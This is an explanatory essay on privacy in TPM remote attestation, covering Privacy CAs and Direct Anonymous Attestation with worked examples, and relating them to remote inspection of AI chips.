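# Privacy Certificate Authorities and Direct Anonymous Attestation in the TPM Standards, and What They Teach About Identifying AI Chips

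## Why attestation can expose a chip's identity

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip on the motherboard of most commercial PCs and servers. It holds cryptographic keys and signs statements about the computer around it. In remote attestation, the computer uses such a statement to show a distant party that it contains a genuine TPM and which software it has started. A company might use this to keep laptops with altered software off its network. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a reference document from the body that writes many of the internet's standards, gives the example of a bank whose systems deal only with machines shown to be in a good state.

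A signature that proves a chip is genuine can also reveal which chip made it. Everyone who requests an attestation then receives, in effect, a serial number for the user's computer. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), the industry consortium behind the TPM standards, has standardised two ways to address this: a trusted intermediary called a Privacy CA, and a cryptographic scheme called Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA). The drafters of any international agreement that let inspectors check AI chips remotely would likewise have to decide how much a signature should reveal to an inspector about the chip that made it.

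### Keys, signatures and certificates

TPMs rely on public-key cryptography, which pairs a private key that its holder keeps secret with a public key that anyone may have. The holder combines a message with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed the message or signed it with a different private key.

Checking a signature does not show who or what holds the private key. Certificates provide this information. A certificate is a statement that links a public key to its holder, signed by a party the checker already trusts. An organisation that issues certificates is called a certificate authority, or CA.

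Each TPM has an endorsement key (EK), a long-lived key pair unique to that chip. The private key stays inside the chip, and the manufacturer normally certifies the EK. According to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Specification Architecture Overview* (2007), the certificate lists the manufacturer's name, the model number, the version and the EK public key. The TPM signs attestations with another key pair that it generates, an attestation identity key (AIK), which TPM 2.0 calls an attestation key. One chip can have many AIKs.

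### One round of attestation

A TPM has no connection of its own to the outside world, so all its messages pass through the host, meaning the computer and software around it. As Birkholz and colleagues point out, another component also has to supply the TPM with measurements of the computer, because the TPM does not take them itself.

A measurement here is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of code, which comes out differently if the code changes. When the computer starts, each program measures the next one before handing over control: the start-up code measures the operating system's loader, the loader measures the operating system, and so on. The results go into special memory slots in the TPM, the Platform Configuration Registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into one of these registers. It can only extend what is already there, by the rule

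new PCR value = SHA-1(old PCR value + measured data)

where SHA-1 is a hash function and the plus sign means joining the two end to end. The final value therefore depends on every measurement and on their order. A malicious loader may well run, but the code before it has already measured it, and the loader cannot take that measurement back out. The Trusted Computing Group describes this as deliberate: a computer may enter any state, including an insecure one, but it must not be able to misreport that state.

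The attestation itself is a short exchange. The Trusted Computing Group and Sfyrakis and Gross (2020), in *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures*, describe it in much the same way:

1. The verifier, the party that wants the assurance, asks for PCR values and supplies a nonce, an unpredictable number for this one occasion.
2. Software on the host collects the log of measurements since start-up.
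3. The TPM signs the PCR values and the nonce with an AIK.
4. The host returns the signed values, the log and the certificates that vouch for the TPM.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates, recomputes the PCR values from the log, and decides whether the software on the list is acceptable.

Without the nonce, a host could record a signature while its software was clean and resend it later. The log can sit in ordinary memory because an altered log would no longer match the signed value. An attacker can still destroy the log, which makes the attestation fail. Newer documents split the last step between two parties, one that appraises the evidence and a "relying party" that acts on the result. The TPM literature mostly uses "verifier" for both.

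### Two simple designs, and why they fail

Anyone can generate a key pair in ordinary software and use it to sign PCR values that describe an uncompromised machine, and the signature will be mathematically valid. So the verifier needs proof that the AIK's private key is inside a genuine TPM, which signs only the values its registers actually hold. In his chapter *Direct Anonymous Attestation Explained*, Camenisch (2007), one of the inventors of DAA, treats the central problem as how a TPM can prove that an authentic TPM generated the AIK. He considers two easy solutions and rejects both.

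One way is for the chip to vouch for each AIK with its EK, which the manufacturer has already certified, and send the EK certificate along. This convinces the verifier, but it also gives every verifier the same unique public key. Suppose a laptop attests to a bank, a newspaper and a medical forum. If the three compare records, they can see that the same machine visited all of them, and the newspaper and the forum can learn the customer's name from the bank. Ge and Tate, in *A Direct Anonymous Attestation Scheme for Embedded Devices* (2007), describe this loss of privacy in two stages: the EK links the transactions, and then a single tie to the user's identity exposes them all. Using a fresh AIK for each website doesn't help, because each one comes with the same EK certificate. The user also can't delete the EK like a browser cookie, because it comes with the hardware.

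Whether linkability is a defect depends on the verifier. The Trusted Computing Group lists asset management among the intended uses of a TPM, and an employer that keeps an inventory of its laptops wants to know exactly which machine has answered. Linkability is a defect when the verifier is a stranger, or when several verifiers might share what they know.

The opposite approach is to give every TPM the same private key. All chips then produce indistinguishable signatures, so a verifier learns only that some TPM signed. This protects privacy very well, but if anyone extracts the key from one chip and publishes it, any software can pass itself off as a TPM. Verifiers could stop accepting the key, but that would also shut out every genuine chip.

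The TPM's designers did not rule out key extraction. Arthur and Challener (2015) report in *History of the TPM*, the opening chapter of a handbook for developers, that the TCG chose not to make resistance to physical attack a design goal and left manufacturers to compete on physical protection. By 2005 nearly every commercial PC contained a TPM, so an attacker could buy as many as needed and work on the weakest make. If all the chips shared a key, extracting it from one would let the attacker impersonate all the others.

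Researchers call a TPM "rogue" if someone has extracted its secret key, although verifiers are then usually dealing with software that uses the stolen key. If each chip has its own EK, a rogue is easy to deal with once someone has noticed it, because removing its EK from the list of valid ones doesn't affect any other chip.

### Four demands on any better design

Any better design has to meet four demands at once, and they pull against each other.

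Attestation has to be authentic, meaning that a verifier accepts signatures only from genuine TPMs. This must hold even when the host is hostile, since the host's owner may be the person trying to cheat. Attestation also has to keep verifiers from learning which chip signed. This privacy guarantee covers only users whose host software is honest, because no cryptography can protect a user from a corrupted host. Camenisch notes that malicious software on the host could attach an identifier to every message the TPM sends.

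The design also has to let someone detect rogue TPMs. If a stolen key has been published, a verifier can test signatures against it. If the thieves have kept the key to themselves, the main clue is that there are far more requests than one computer could plausibly make. Noticing this requires someone to link requests made with the same key, which the privacy protections are supposed to prevent. This conflict is much harder to remove than the others, and a good deal of the engineering in both the Privacy CA and DAA goes into deciding who may link requests and over what period.

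The chip also had to be very cheap, Arthur and Challener recall, so the designers moved everything that was not strictly necessary into software on the host. In the early TPMs, a data structure had to be small enough for a single encryption with a 2,048-bit key, which left 256 bytes. The group later considered giving the TPM a battery so that it could keep time, but concluded that the benefit would not justify the price. An elaborate anonymity scheme had to run on a chip of this kind, or run partly on a host that the verifier does not trust.

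A certified key for each chip does well on all of these demands except privacy. A key shared by all chips is private and cheap, but it makes rogue chips undetectable, and once it leaks, it no longer proves that a chip is genuine.

### Named, pseudonymous and anonymous

The two failed designs sit at opposite ends of a range, and there is useful ground between them.

A chip is *named* if the verifier learns which chip signed. Naming a chip does not by itself identify its user, but one outside record may be enough to connect the two, as the bank example shows.

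With a *pseudonymous* chip, the verifier learns only that the same unnamed chip has signed before. A café's stamp card works the same way if it has no name on it. The staff can see that the holder has bought nine coffees, and they can refuse a card with suspiciously many stamps, without knowing whose it is. Another café has its own cards and cannot match them to the first café's.

An *anonymous* chip's signature shows only that some valid chip signed. A cinema ticket bought with cash is similar, because the usher can tell that the ticket is valid but not whether the same person came last week.

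DAA can provide different degrees of anonymity. The scheme introduced in *Direct Anonymous Attestation* (Brickell, Camenisch and Chen, 2004) lets the user and the recipient agree, for each signature, whether it should be linkable to another. Camenisch says in *Better Privacy for Trusted Computing Platforms* (2004) that the result can range from full identification to full anonymity, depending on the verifier's policy on how often to change one input.

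### From TPM 1.1b to TPM 2.0

The standards date from January 1999, when Compaq, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, according to FIDIS, a European research network on digital identity. The alliance published its first full specification in February 2001. Version 1.1b, the Trusted Computing Group's *TCPA Main Specification* (2002), became the basis of the first widely deployed TPMs in 2003. The alliance became the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) in April of that year. To protect a chip's identity, version 1.1b offered the Privacy CA, an authority that checks the EK and then certifies an AIK without telling verifiers which TPM it belongs to.

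TPM 1.2 added DAA. Arthur and Challener say this was because privacy groups complained that hardly anyone was running a Privacy CA. They date the development of version 1.2 to 2005–2009, but that must refer to its later revisions, because Camenisch had already described DAA as part of the 1.2 specification in 2004.

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) redesigned the standard for TPM 2.0 so that it could replace one algorithm with another. Around 2005 cryptographers had found a serious weakness in SHA-1, which was built into TPM 1.2 throughout. The TCG's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (October 2013) is an early published revision of TPM 2.0. The original DAA used RSA, an older kind of public-key cryptography that needs long keys. TPM 2.0 supports ECDAA, a form based on elliptic curves, which need much shorter keys. The TCG still maintains the standard, and its *TPM 2.0 Library* reached version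 185 in March 2026.

The Trusted Computing Group (TCG) kept the Privacy CA when it introduced DAA, even though DAA was designed to fix the older method's faults and is often described as its successor. Version 1.2 left the existing programming interfaces unchanged so that software for 1.1b would keep working, and in 2007 the TCG was still describing two ways to get a usable AIK, one through a Privacy CA and one through an attestation protocol. Sfyrakis and Gross's survey, which also covers TPM 2.0, lists both methods for the TPM. Manufacturers and software developers could therefore choose between them, or use neither.

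## How a Privacy CA works and why it drew objections

With a Privacy CA between the chip and the verifier, the verifier sees only the attestation identity key (AIK) and its certificate, never the endorsement key (EK). It therefore has to trust the CA's claim that a genuine TPM holds the AIK.

### How a chip gets its certificate

In TPM 1.2 the exchange has six steps:

1. The host tells the TPM to run the command TPM_MakeIdentity. The TPM generates an AIK, keeps the private key and returns the public key. It also uses the new AIK to sign a short statement that identifies the CA the host has chosen.
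2. The host sends the CA the AIK public key, the signed statement and the EK certificate. It encrypts all of this for the CA, since anyone who read it on the way would learn which chip the AIK belongs to.
3. The CA checks the manufacturer's signature on the EK certificate and makes sure that it has not blocked this EK. It then signs a certificate for the AIK that does not mention the EK.
4. The CA encrypts the AIK certificate with a fresh key, K. It encrypts K in turn, together with a hash of the AIK public key, so that only the private EK can decrypt them. It sends both packages to the host.
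5. The host passes the package containing K to the TPM with the command TPM_ActivateIdentity. The TPM decrypts it and compares the hash with the AIK. If they match, the TPM releases K, and the host uses K to decrypt the certificate.
6. The host shows the certificate to the verifier, along with PCR values that the TPM has signed with the AIK.

In Camenisch's outline of the protocol, the CA has a list of the EKs of all valid TPMs. This list would also cover chips whose manufacturers never supplied an EK certificate.

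### How the encryption ties the AIK to the EK

When the request arrives, the CA has no evidence that the EK and the AIK are in the same chip. An EK certificate is not secret, so a cheat could copy one from a genuine TPM and submit it with an AIK made in ordinary software. The obvious remedy would be to have the EK sign the AIK, but in TPM 1.2 the EK can only decrypt. The CA therefore tests the chip by sending it something to decrypt:

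package 1 = AIK certificate, encrypted with K

package 2 = K and SHA-1(AIK public key), encrypted with the EK public key

An attacker who has only copied someone's EK certificate cannot open package 2, so he never obtains K and cannot read the certificate in package 1. An attacker who owns a genuine TPM can send his own chip's EK certificate with an AIK made in software. His TPM can decrypt package 2, but the hash inside belongs to a key that the TPM does not hold, so the TPM does not release K. He also can't build a new package with a different hash, because he would already need to know K.

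Using two packages also suits a cheap chip, because an early TPM could decrypt only 256 bytes at a time. K and a 20-byte hash fit easily within that limit, but a whole certificate might not.

TPM 2.0 uses the same scheme with different commands. The host creates the attestation key, now called an AK, with a general key-creation command. The CA then prepares its package with TPM2_MakeCredential, and the chip opens it with TPM2_ActivateCredential. The "credential" in these commands is just a short secret that the CA wants to deliver, such as K. TPM2_MakeCredential needs no private key, so the CA can do the same calculation in ordinary software.

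The newer version, TPM 2.0, also binds the secret to the rules for the AK's use. It gives every key a Name, a hash of the public key and its rules, which include whether the private key may ever leave the chip and whether it may sign only data that the TPM itself has produced. The CA encrypts a random seed with the EK public key. It derives from the seed the keys that encrypt the secret and protect it against changes, and includes the AK's Name in the calculation. The chip repeats the calculation with the Name of the AK it holds and releases the secret only if the results agree. A user therefore cannot tell the CA that a key is locked inside the chip and then activate one that can leave it.

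### What each party learns

If everyone follows the protocol and keeps their records to themselves, nobody has the full picture.

| | The CA alone | A verifier alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which chip it is (the EK) | Yes | No | Yes |
| The AIK public key | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which services the chip uses | No, only when it asks for certificates | Only the verifier's own | Yes, for every verifier that shares its records |
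| What software the computer runs | No | Yes | Yes, for an identified chip |
| Whether two AIKs belong to the same chip | Yes | No | Yes |

The AIK public key is the weak point because it appears in both the CA's records, alongside the EK, and the verifier's records, alongside the user's activity. Anyone with both sets of records can link the activity to the EK with a single lookup, without breaking any cryptography.

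### One AIK or many

The host can use the same AIK for years, which makes the chip pseudonymous. If the bank, the newspaper and the medical forum from the earlier example all see the same AIK, they can link the laptop's visits just as they could with an EK. Using a separate AIK for each site prevents this, although each site can still link the laptop's repeat visits to that site.

To prevent even that, the host has to use a new AIK for every transaction. Kuntze and Schmidt, in *Trusted Computing in Mobile Action*, propose this for mobile phones and compare the AIKs to the one-time codes that banks give their customers. A phone collects a batch of certified AIKs and uses one for each transaction. When only one is left, the phone uses it to obtain the next batch. Kuntze and Schmidt point out that a phone usually has a single owner, so an AIK that stands for the device can easily come to stand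 for the person.

Using a new certificate for each attestation creates a lot of work for the CA. Suppose that 100 million computers each attest 20 times a day. The CA would have to issue two billion certificates daily, or about 23,000 every second, and each one requires a signature and an encryption. Issuing certificates in batches reduces how often a computer has to contact the CA, but not the number of certificates. The TPM also has to generate a key pair for each certificate, which is slow on a cheap chip.

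### The objections

An ordinary certificate authority can keep its most valuable signing key on a machine with no network connection, because it rarely needs the key. A Privacy CA has to answer requests all day, and Camenisch complains that it must be both highly available and as secure as an authority that normally works offline. An attacker who stole a Privacy CA's signing key could certify any number of AIKs made in software, and every verifier that trusted the CA would accept them.

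Camenisch also says that the CA has to take part in every transaction, but this is true only if the host fetches each AIK at the moment of use. A computer that reuses an AIK or keeps a batch in reserve can get through an outage of a few hours. Availability is therefore a real problem, but mostly one of expense, and large internet services solve similar problems every day.

The CA's records are harder to deal with. If the CA and a verifier collude, they can identify the chip behind any transaction. Camenisch points out that the verifier may also get the records without collusion. A thief could publish them, or a court could order the CA to hand them over. A leak today would identify chips even in transactions from years ago if the verifier had kept the old AIKs. The Article 29 Working Party, the European Union's advisory body on data protection, warned in its *Working Document on Trusted Computing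 Platforms* (2004) that concentrating data always brings additional risks. It could foresee a single trusted party controlling "huge amounts of authentication information".

Camenisch considers trust the more serious drawback, since it was not clear who would provide the service. The user has to trust the CA to be discreet, and the verifier has to trust it to certify only keys inside genuine TPMs. A CA run by the verifier would give the user no privacy, and the verifier would have no reason to believe certificates from a CA run by the user. In 2004 nobody filled this role, though companies such as Microsoft later ran attestation CAs. The Working Party asked the TCG who the trusted third party would be and what it would do. States that agreed to inspect each other's AI chips would face the same question, since both sides would have to accept one CA or find a way to divide its job.

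### Deleting the logs, or choosing another CA

A defender of the Privacy CA can reply that it doesn't have to keep the dangerous records. After issuing a certificate, it could delete its record of which EK the AIK belonged to. It could still count the requests for each EK, which is enough to detect a chip that requests suspiciously many certificates.

Deleting the records would help protect against later leaks, since a thief who broke in would find no history to steal. But neither the user nor the verifier can check that the CA has deleted anything, and a CA that is honest today may come under new management or a secret order to start keeping records. Deletion also creates a problem for verifiers. If someone later extracts a chip's keys, the CA can refuse the chip's future requests but can no longer identify which existing certificates belong to it. Certificates that expire quickly limit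 the damage, but they make hosts return to the CA more often.

The other common reply is that users can choose a CA they trust, perhaps one run by a privacy organisation or in a country with strict laws. The Working Party noted that a CA established in Europe would have to comply with data protection rules. Letting users choose also spreads the records over several organisations, so no single break-in would expose everyone.

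However, a user can choose only among the CAs that the verifier also accepts. If a bank accepts just one, the user has no choice. Choosing an unusual CA can also reveal who the user is, because the AIK certificate shows which CA signed it. The group of chips that could have produced a given signature is called the anonymity set. A CA with 200 customers gives each of them a much smaller anonymity set than a CA with 50 million, however honest its staff.

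The Working Party pointed out that a TPM's user is not always its owner, since in a company the owner is the employer. In TPM 1.2, both TPM_MakeIdentity and TPM_ActivateIdentity require the owner's authorisation, so the employer, rather than the employee, can decide which AIKs exist and which CA certifies them.

These objections matter little where everyone already depends on a central authority. FIDIS makes this point about identity management systems, where a central body has to vouch for users' identities anyway. That body can also serve as the Privacy CA, and it learns little new by doing so. A company that checks its own laptops is in a similar position. The objections are strongest on the open internet, where users and verifiers don't know each other and have no authority in common.

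### Public criticism from 2002 to 2004

Chips with unique identifiers were already controversial when the TPM appeared. Intel had put such an identifier in its Pentium III processor, and the Working Party cited the reaction as an example of how privacy risks can set back a security feature.

*Formal analysis of privacy in Direct Anonymous Attestation schemes* (Smyth, Ryan and Chen, 2015) names Richard Stallman and Ross Anderson among those who saw the TPM as a threat to privacy. Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, also expected computers to obey the companies behind the technology instead of their owners, so in 2002 he called it "treacherous computing". Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher, likewise argued in *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003) that control of a PC would pass from its owner to the people who wrote its software.

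Better cryptography does not answer this objection, which is separate from the one about logs and collusion. A film company, for example, could use attestation to refuse service to anyone running a media player it dislikes. It would need to know only what software is running, not which chip answered. *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95* (Schoen, 2004), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also traced the "intense criticism" of the TCG to the projected applications of the TPM.

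The Working Party raised both concerns. It thought that TPMs could improve security in companies, but it was less sure how consumers would benefit. It warned that applications built on TPMs could also work against users, for instance if the content industry used them to regain control over digital content. It doubted that people would still be free to refuse a TPM once they needed one to take part in the information society. It also wanted privacy protection that required no action from users, because the average user would not understand the system. This is a reason not to leave people to find a trustworthy CA themselves.

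The Working Party welcomed DAA, which by then was part of version 1.2, but with reservations. Applications would choose between DAA and a Privacy CA, so users could not count on getting the more private option. The Working Party also insisted that nobody should speak of anonymity where a verifier could profile a user or link the user to a name. It asked the TCG to promote random identifiers as the first choice and to keep any names in use only briefly. It admitted that DAA's performance was hard to judge because there was so little practical experience with this kind of cryptography.

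According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *TCG article 29 reply* (2004), the TCG sent a short reply with a list of questions and answers two weeks later, on 6 February. The Center found little new in it.

### Why the TCG wanted an alternative

The designers of DAA mostly give technical reasons for objecting to a Privacy CA. Camenisch lists the burden of keeping it constantly available, the danger of collusion and the lack of an obvious operator. Chen (2005), in *Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA)*, explains that "direct" means a proof without a trusted third party. Camenisch worked at IBM, Chen at HP and their co-designer Ernie Brickell at Intel, all founding companies of the original alliance.

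There was also political pressure. The Working Party's specialists met the TCG several times during 2003, and the Working Party later said the TCG had adopted several of its suggestions in version 1.2. It did not say whether DAA was one of them. Its published paper cannot have prompted DAA, because the TCG announced TPM 1.2 on 5 November 2003, more than two months before the Working Party adopted the paper (Trusted Computing Group, 2004). The private meetings may have had some influence. By June 2004 the TCG was presenting "user control and privacy" to a US government audience as part of its design goal (Trusted Computing Group, 2004).

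Arthur and Challener remember the complaint that hardly anyone was running a Privacy CA, which was both a technical and a political problem. Without that service, the protocol could not protect users. The TCG could improve the cryptography itself, but it could not make anyone set up a trustworthy CA. DAA still needs an outside party to check each chip before giving it a credential, but that party no longer has to certify every new AIK.

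The change came too late for users of existing machines. Atmel, Infineon and National Semiconductor were already selling chips based on version 1.1b, which had no DAA commands, and IBM and HP were shipping computers containing those chips.

Camenisch also conceded in 2004 that the older method made it harder for a verifier to link a user's visits. If the user has a fresh AIK for each transaction, the verifier needs the CA's help to link them. Under the TCG's proposal for DAA, a verifier could recognise a returning chip on its own, because it needed some way to notice when a stolen key was being used heavily.

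## How Direct Anonymous Attestation works

In Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), the outside party is an issuer, which could be the chip's manufacturer. The issuer checks the TPM's endorsement key (EK) once and gives the TPM a credential. From then on, the TPM can prove to any verifier that it holds a credential from this issuer without showing the credential, so verifiers have nothing to look up in the issuer's records.

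Brickell and colleagues' scheme has three phases. In Join, the TPM gets its credential. In Sign, the TPM and its host produce a signature that contains the proof. In Verify, anyone with the issuer's public key can check the signature. All three phases depend on a way to prove knowledge of a secret without revealing it.

### Proving knowledge of a secret

The simplest proof of this kind is a protocol by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr. It uses powers of a number modulo a prime, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. Modulo 23, the powers of 4 take eleven different values and then repeat:

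| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 4, modulo 23 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 6 | 1 |

The base is written ζ (zeta), so here ζ = 4. A TPM with the secret f = 7 computes N = ζ^f = 8 and makes N public. Finding f from N means finding the exponent that turns 4 into 8, called a discrete logarithm. In this small example, the exponent can be looked up in the table. The real scheme uses a prime of 1,632 bits and about 2^208 possible exponents, and nobody knows a practical way to find the right one.

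The TPM can now prove that it knows f:

1. The TPM picks a random number r, say 3, and sends t = ζ^r = 18.
2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, say 6.
3. The TPM computes s = r + c·f = 3 + 42 = 45. Because the powers repeat after eleven steps, it can reduce this modulo 11, and it sends s = 1.
4. The verifier checks that ζ^s = t·N^c modulo 23. The left side is 4^1 = 4. The right side is 18·8^6 = 18·13 = 234, which leaves a remainder of 4.

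The two sides agree because ζ^(r + c·f) is the same as ζ^r·(ζ^f)^c.

A cheat who does not know f can pass only by guessing the challenge. Suppose he expects c = 6. He picks s = 5 and works backwards to t = 8, which makes the check succeed. If the verifier does send 6, he passes. If the verifier sends 2, he needs an s for which 4^s = 8·8^2 = 6, so he has to find a discrete logarithm. With eleven possible challenges, his guess succeeds one time in eleven. DAA's challenges are 160 bits long, so a guess has almost no chance of succeeding.

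The cheat's trick also shows why the verifier learns nothing about f. Anyone can write down t = 8, c = 6, s = 5 without knowing f, and this record looks just like one from an honest conversation. A real record therefore gives the verifier no information about f that it could not have produced alone. A proof with this property is called "zero-knowledge".

The TPM must never use the same r twice. If it used r = 3 to answer both the challenges 6 and 2, its answers would be 1 and 6, and anyone could calculate f = (6 − 1)/(2 − 6) = 7 modulo 11. The same calculation makes the proof convincing, because someone who could answer two different challenges for one t could work out f, and so effectively knows it already.

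### From a proof to a signature

An attestation has to cover a particular message, and it is more convenient if the verifier doesn't have to send a challenge halfway through. A method by Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir achieves both by letting the prover compute the challenge with a hash function H:

c = H(ζ, N, t, m)

where m is the message. The prover can't choose t to suit a challenge he has guessed, because a different t gives a different c. The signature consists of c and s. To check it, the verifier computes t = ζ^s·N^(−c), hashes again and compares the result with c. If anyone has changed the message, the hashes differ.

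This signature shows that the signer knows the f used to compute N, but any program can choose its own f. The verifier also needs evidence that an issuer has checked the chip that holds f.

### Join: how the TPM gets its credential

The issuer provides this evidence by signing f without seeing it, using a signature scheme designed by Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya. In principle, someone could prove in zero knowledge that they hold almost any kind of signature, but Camenisch notes that such a proof would usually be very inefficient. Camenisch-Lysyanskaya signatures consist of powers of fixed numbers, so a larger version of Schnorr's protocol can be used to prove that someone holds one.

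The equations below follow Camenisch's account of 2007, which includes some later improvements to signing. They use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| n, R, S, Z | The issuer's public key: a 2,048-bit number n and three numbers modulo n | Everyone |
| The two prime factors of n | The issuer's private key | The issuer |
| f | The TPM's DAA secret | The TPM |
| v | A random number that hides f | The TPM |
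| A, e | The rest of the credential | The host and the issuer |
| Γ | A 1,632-bit prime, the modulus for pseudonyms | Everyone |
| ζ, N | The base of a pseudonym, and the pseudonym ζ^f modulo Γ | Anyone who sees the signature |

Join then works as follows:

1. The TPM picks f and a random number v′. It computes U = R^f·S^v′ modulo n and sends it to the issuer. Because v′ is random, U reveals nothing useful about f, but the TPM can't later claim that U contains a different secret.
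2. The TPM also sends a pseudonym for use with this issuer, computed from f and a base that belongs to the issuer. It proves in zero knowledge that it knows f and v′ and that U and the pseudonym contain the same f.
3. The issuer encrypts a random number with the EK public key. The TPM decrypts the number and returns a hash of it together with U. This shows that U came from the chip with that EK, in much the same way as the Privacy CA's test.
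4. The issuer checks that the pseudonym does not match a known stolen key. It also looks up which pseudonyms this TPM has used before, since it may not want to give one chip many credentials.
5. The issuer picks a random prime e and a random number v″ and computes A = (Z/(U·S^v″))^(1/e) modulo n. It sends A, e and v″ to the host, with a proof that it has computed A correctly.
6. The host keeps A and e. It passes v″ to the TPM, which stores f and v = v′ + v″.

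Raising A to the power e and filling in U gives the equation that makes (A, e, v) a valid signature on f:

A^e·R^f·S^v = Z (modulo n)

Step 5 requires computing an e-th root modulo n. This is easy for someone who knows the prime factors of n and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible for everyone else. Only the issuer knows the factors, so only the issuer can produce a credential.

In practice the TPM splits f into two 104-bit halves, and the public key has a separate R for each half. The prime e has to be longer than the values the issuer signs, so splitting f allows a shorter prime, which the issuer can find more quickly.

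The issuer's proof in step 5 protects the user from a dishonest issuer, who might otherwise choose an A with a recognisable mathematical property that survives when A is disguised during signing. For the same reason, the issuer must publish a proof that R and Z are powers of S. A host needs to check this proof only once, and Camenisch suggests that one representative could check it for all users.

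The security proof for Join holds only if the issuer does not deal with too many chips at once, so Camenisch recommends batches of perhaps 20 to 30, each finished before the next begins. Removing this limit was possible but would have required substantially more code inside the TPM. Even with the limit, the issuer has much less work than a Privacy CA, because each chip needs only one Join for each credential. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for logging in without passwords, allows manufacturers to perform Join on the production line, so the issuer doesn't need an online service.

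### Sign: how the TPM uses its credential

The host can't simply send the credential to a verifier, because the issuer knows A and e and could recognise them. It first disguises A. The host picks a random number w and computes

A′ = A·S^(−w) (modulo n)

If v* = v + e·w, the credential equation still holds:

A′^e·R^f·S^v* = Z (modulo n)

So A′ belongs to an equally valid credential for the same f, but it looks like a random number to anyone who does not know w. The host can safely send A′ but not e, which would be the same every time, so the proof hides e along with f and v*.

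Together, the TPM and the host now prove that they know values e, f and v* for which

A′^e·R^f·S^v* = Z (modulo n) and N = ζ^f (modulo Γ)

They also prove that e and f are of the right size. They do this in five steps:

1. The host sends ζ to the TPM. It is either random or calculated from a string called a basename, and the choice determines who can link the chip's signatures.
2. The TPM computes N = ζ^f modulo Γ. It picks random numbers r_f and r_v and sends the host R^r_f·S^r_v modulo n and t = ζ^r_f modulo Γ.
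3. The host picks random numbers r_e and r_w. It multiplies the TPM's first value by A′^r_e·S^r_w and calls the result T.
4. The host hashes the public key, ζ, A′, N, T, t and the verifier's nonce. The TPM hashes the result again with a random number of its own and the message. This gives the challenge c.
5. The TPM computes s_f = r_f + c·f and s_v = r_v + c·v. The host adds its share by computing s_e = r_e + c·e and s* = s_v + r_w + c·e·w.

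The signature consists of ζ, A′, N, c, the TPM's random number, s_f, s_e and s*.

Each answer has the same form as s = r + c·f in the toy example. But the TPM and the host can't reduce the answers modulo a known number, because finding out when the powers modulo n repeat would amount to factoring n. Instead, they hide the secrets with much longer random numbers. For example, the TPM hides each 104-bit half of f with a 344-bit random number.

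### Verify: how anyone can check the signature

The verifier needs the issuer's public key but doesn't have to contact the issuer. It recovers T and t from the signature:

T = A′^s_e·R^s_f·S^s*·Z^(−c) (modulo n)

t = ζ^s_f·N^(−c) (modulo Γ)

The verifier then repeats the hashing and checks that the result is c. Both equations contain the same s_f, so the f in the pseudonym must be the f that the issuer signed. A cheater with one valid credential therefore can't create a new pseudonym for each visit while the base stays the same.

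The verifier also checks that s_e and s_f are not too long. Without these limits, anyone could use e = 1, pick any f and v, and obtain A by dividing Z by R^f·S^v, with no need to take a root. Finally, the verifier checks that ζ comes from the right basename, if it asked for one, and that N does not match a known stolen key.

A valid signature shows that one of the TPMs with a credential under the issuer's public key signed the message. These TPMs form the anonymity set, so hosts must make sure that the issuer uses the same key for everyone. If the issuer used a different key for each chip, a verifier could identify the chip by seeing which key verified the signature.

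### The assumptions behind the scheme

Brickell and colleagues proved that breaking DAA would require solving problems that mathematicians believe to be infeasible, assuming the hash function is ideal. Nobody has proved DAA secure without such assumptions.

The credentials' protection against forgery depends on the strong RSA assumption, which is that someone who knows n but not its factors, and who receives a random number u, cannot find any w and any exponent e greater than 1 for which w^e = u modulo n. The assumption is called "strong" because the attacker may choose e. A forger can also choose the exponent, because a credential may contain any prime of the right size.

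Anonymity depends on the decisional Diffie-Hellman assumption. For a number δ and random exponents a, b and d, the assumption is that nobody who sees δ, δ^a and δ^b can tell δ^(a·b) from δ^d. In the toy example, a TPM with f = 7 that signs once with the base 4 and once with the base 16 produces the pseudonyms 8 and 18. To link the signatures, an observer has to decide whether the same exponent turns 4 into 8 and 16 into 18. This is the decisional Diffie-Hellman problem with δ = 4, a = 7 and b = 2. It is trivial modulo 23, but nobody knows how to solve it for numbers of the size that DAA uses.

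The proofs also use the random oracle model, which treats the hash function as if it returned a truly random output for each new input. No real hash function does this. Cryptographers widely accept such proofs, but the proofs do not rule out attacks that exploit the inner workings of the actual hash function.

### Dividing the work between the TPM and the host

A TPM could run all of Sign itself, but to keep the chip cheap, the designers gave it only the steps that prevent anyone from signing without the TPM. The host does the steps that protect privacy, such as disguising A, because a malicious host could identify its user anyway.

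A malicious host still can't attest without the TPM. It knows A and e but not f or v. The TPM uses f and v only to compute pseudonyms and zero-knowledge proofs, which don't reveal them. Removing the malicious software restores the user's privacy, because the host can disguise A differently in each new signature.

Different parties can do different kinds of damage:

| Corrupt party | Can it produce false attestations? | Can it reveal which chip signed? |
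|---|---|---|
| Host | No, it needs the TPM to sign | Yes, for its own user |
| TPM | Yes, it can sign false measurements | Yes, by hiding an identifier in its messages |
| Issuer | Yes, by giving credentials to software | No, if hosts have checked its key and proofs |
| Verifier | No | No, though it can link signatures that use the same base |

The host can't see what the TPM is doing, so a corrupt TPM could reveal its identity in its signatures without being detected. The TPM contributes a random number to every signature, and a chip built to do this could substitute its encrypted serial number, which would look random to the host. *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, warns of such a hidden channel in a proposed change to TPM 2.0 and calls attacks of this kind "very realistic". DAA's anonymity therefore depends on the chip's manufacturer as well as on the mathematics.

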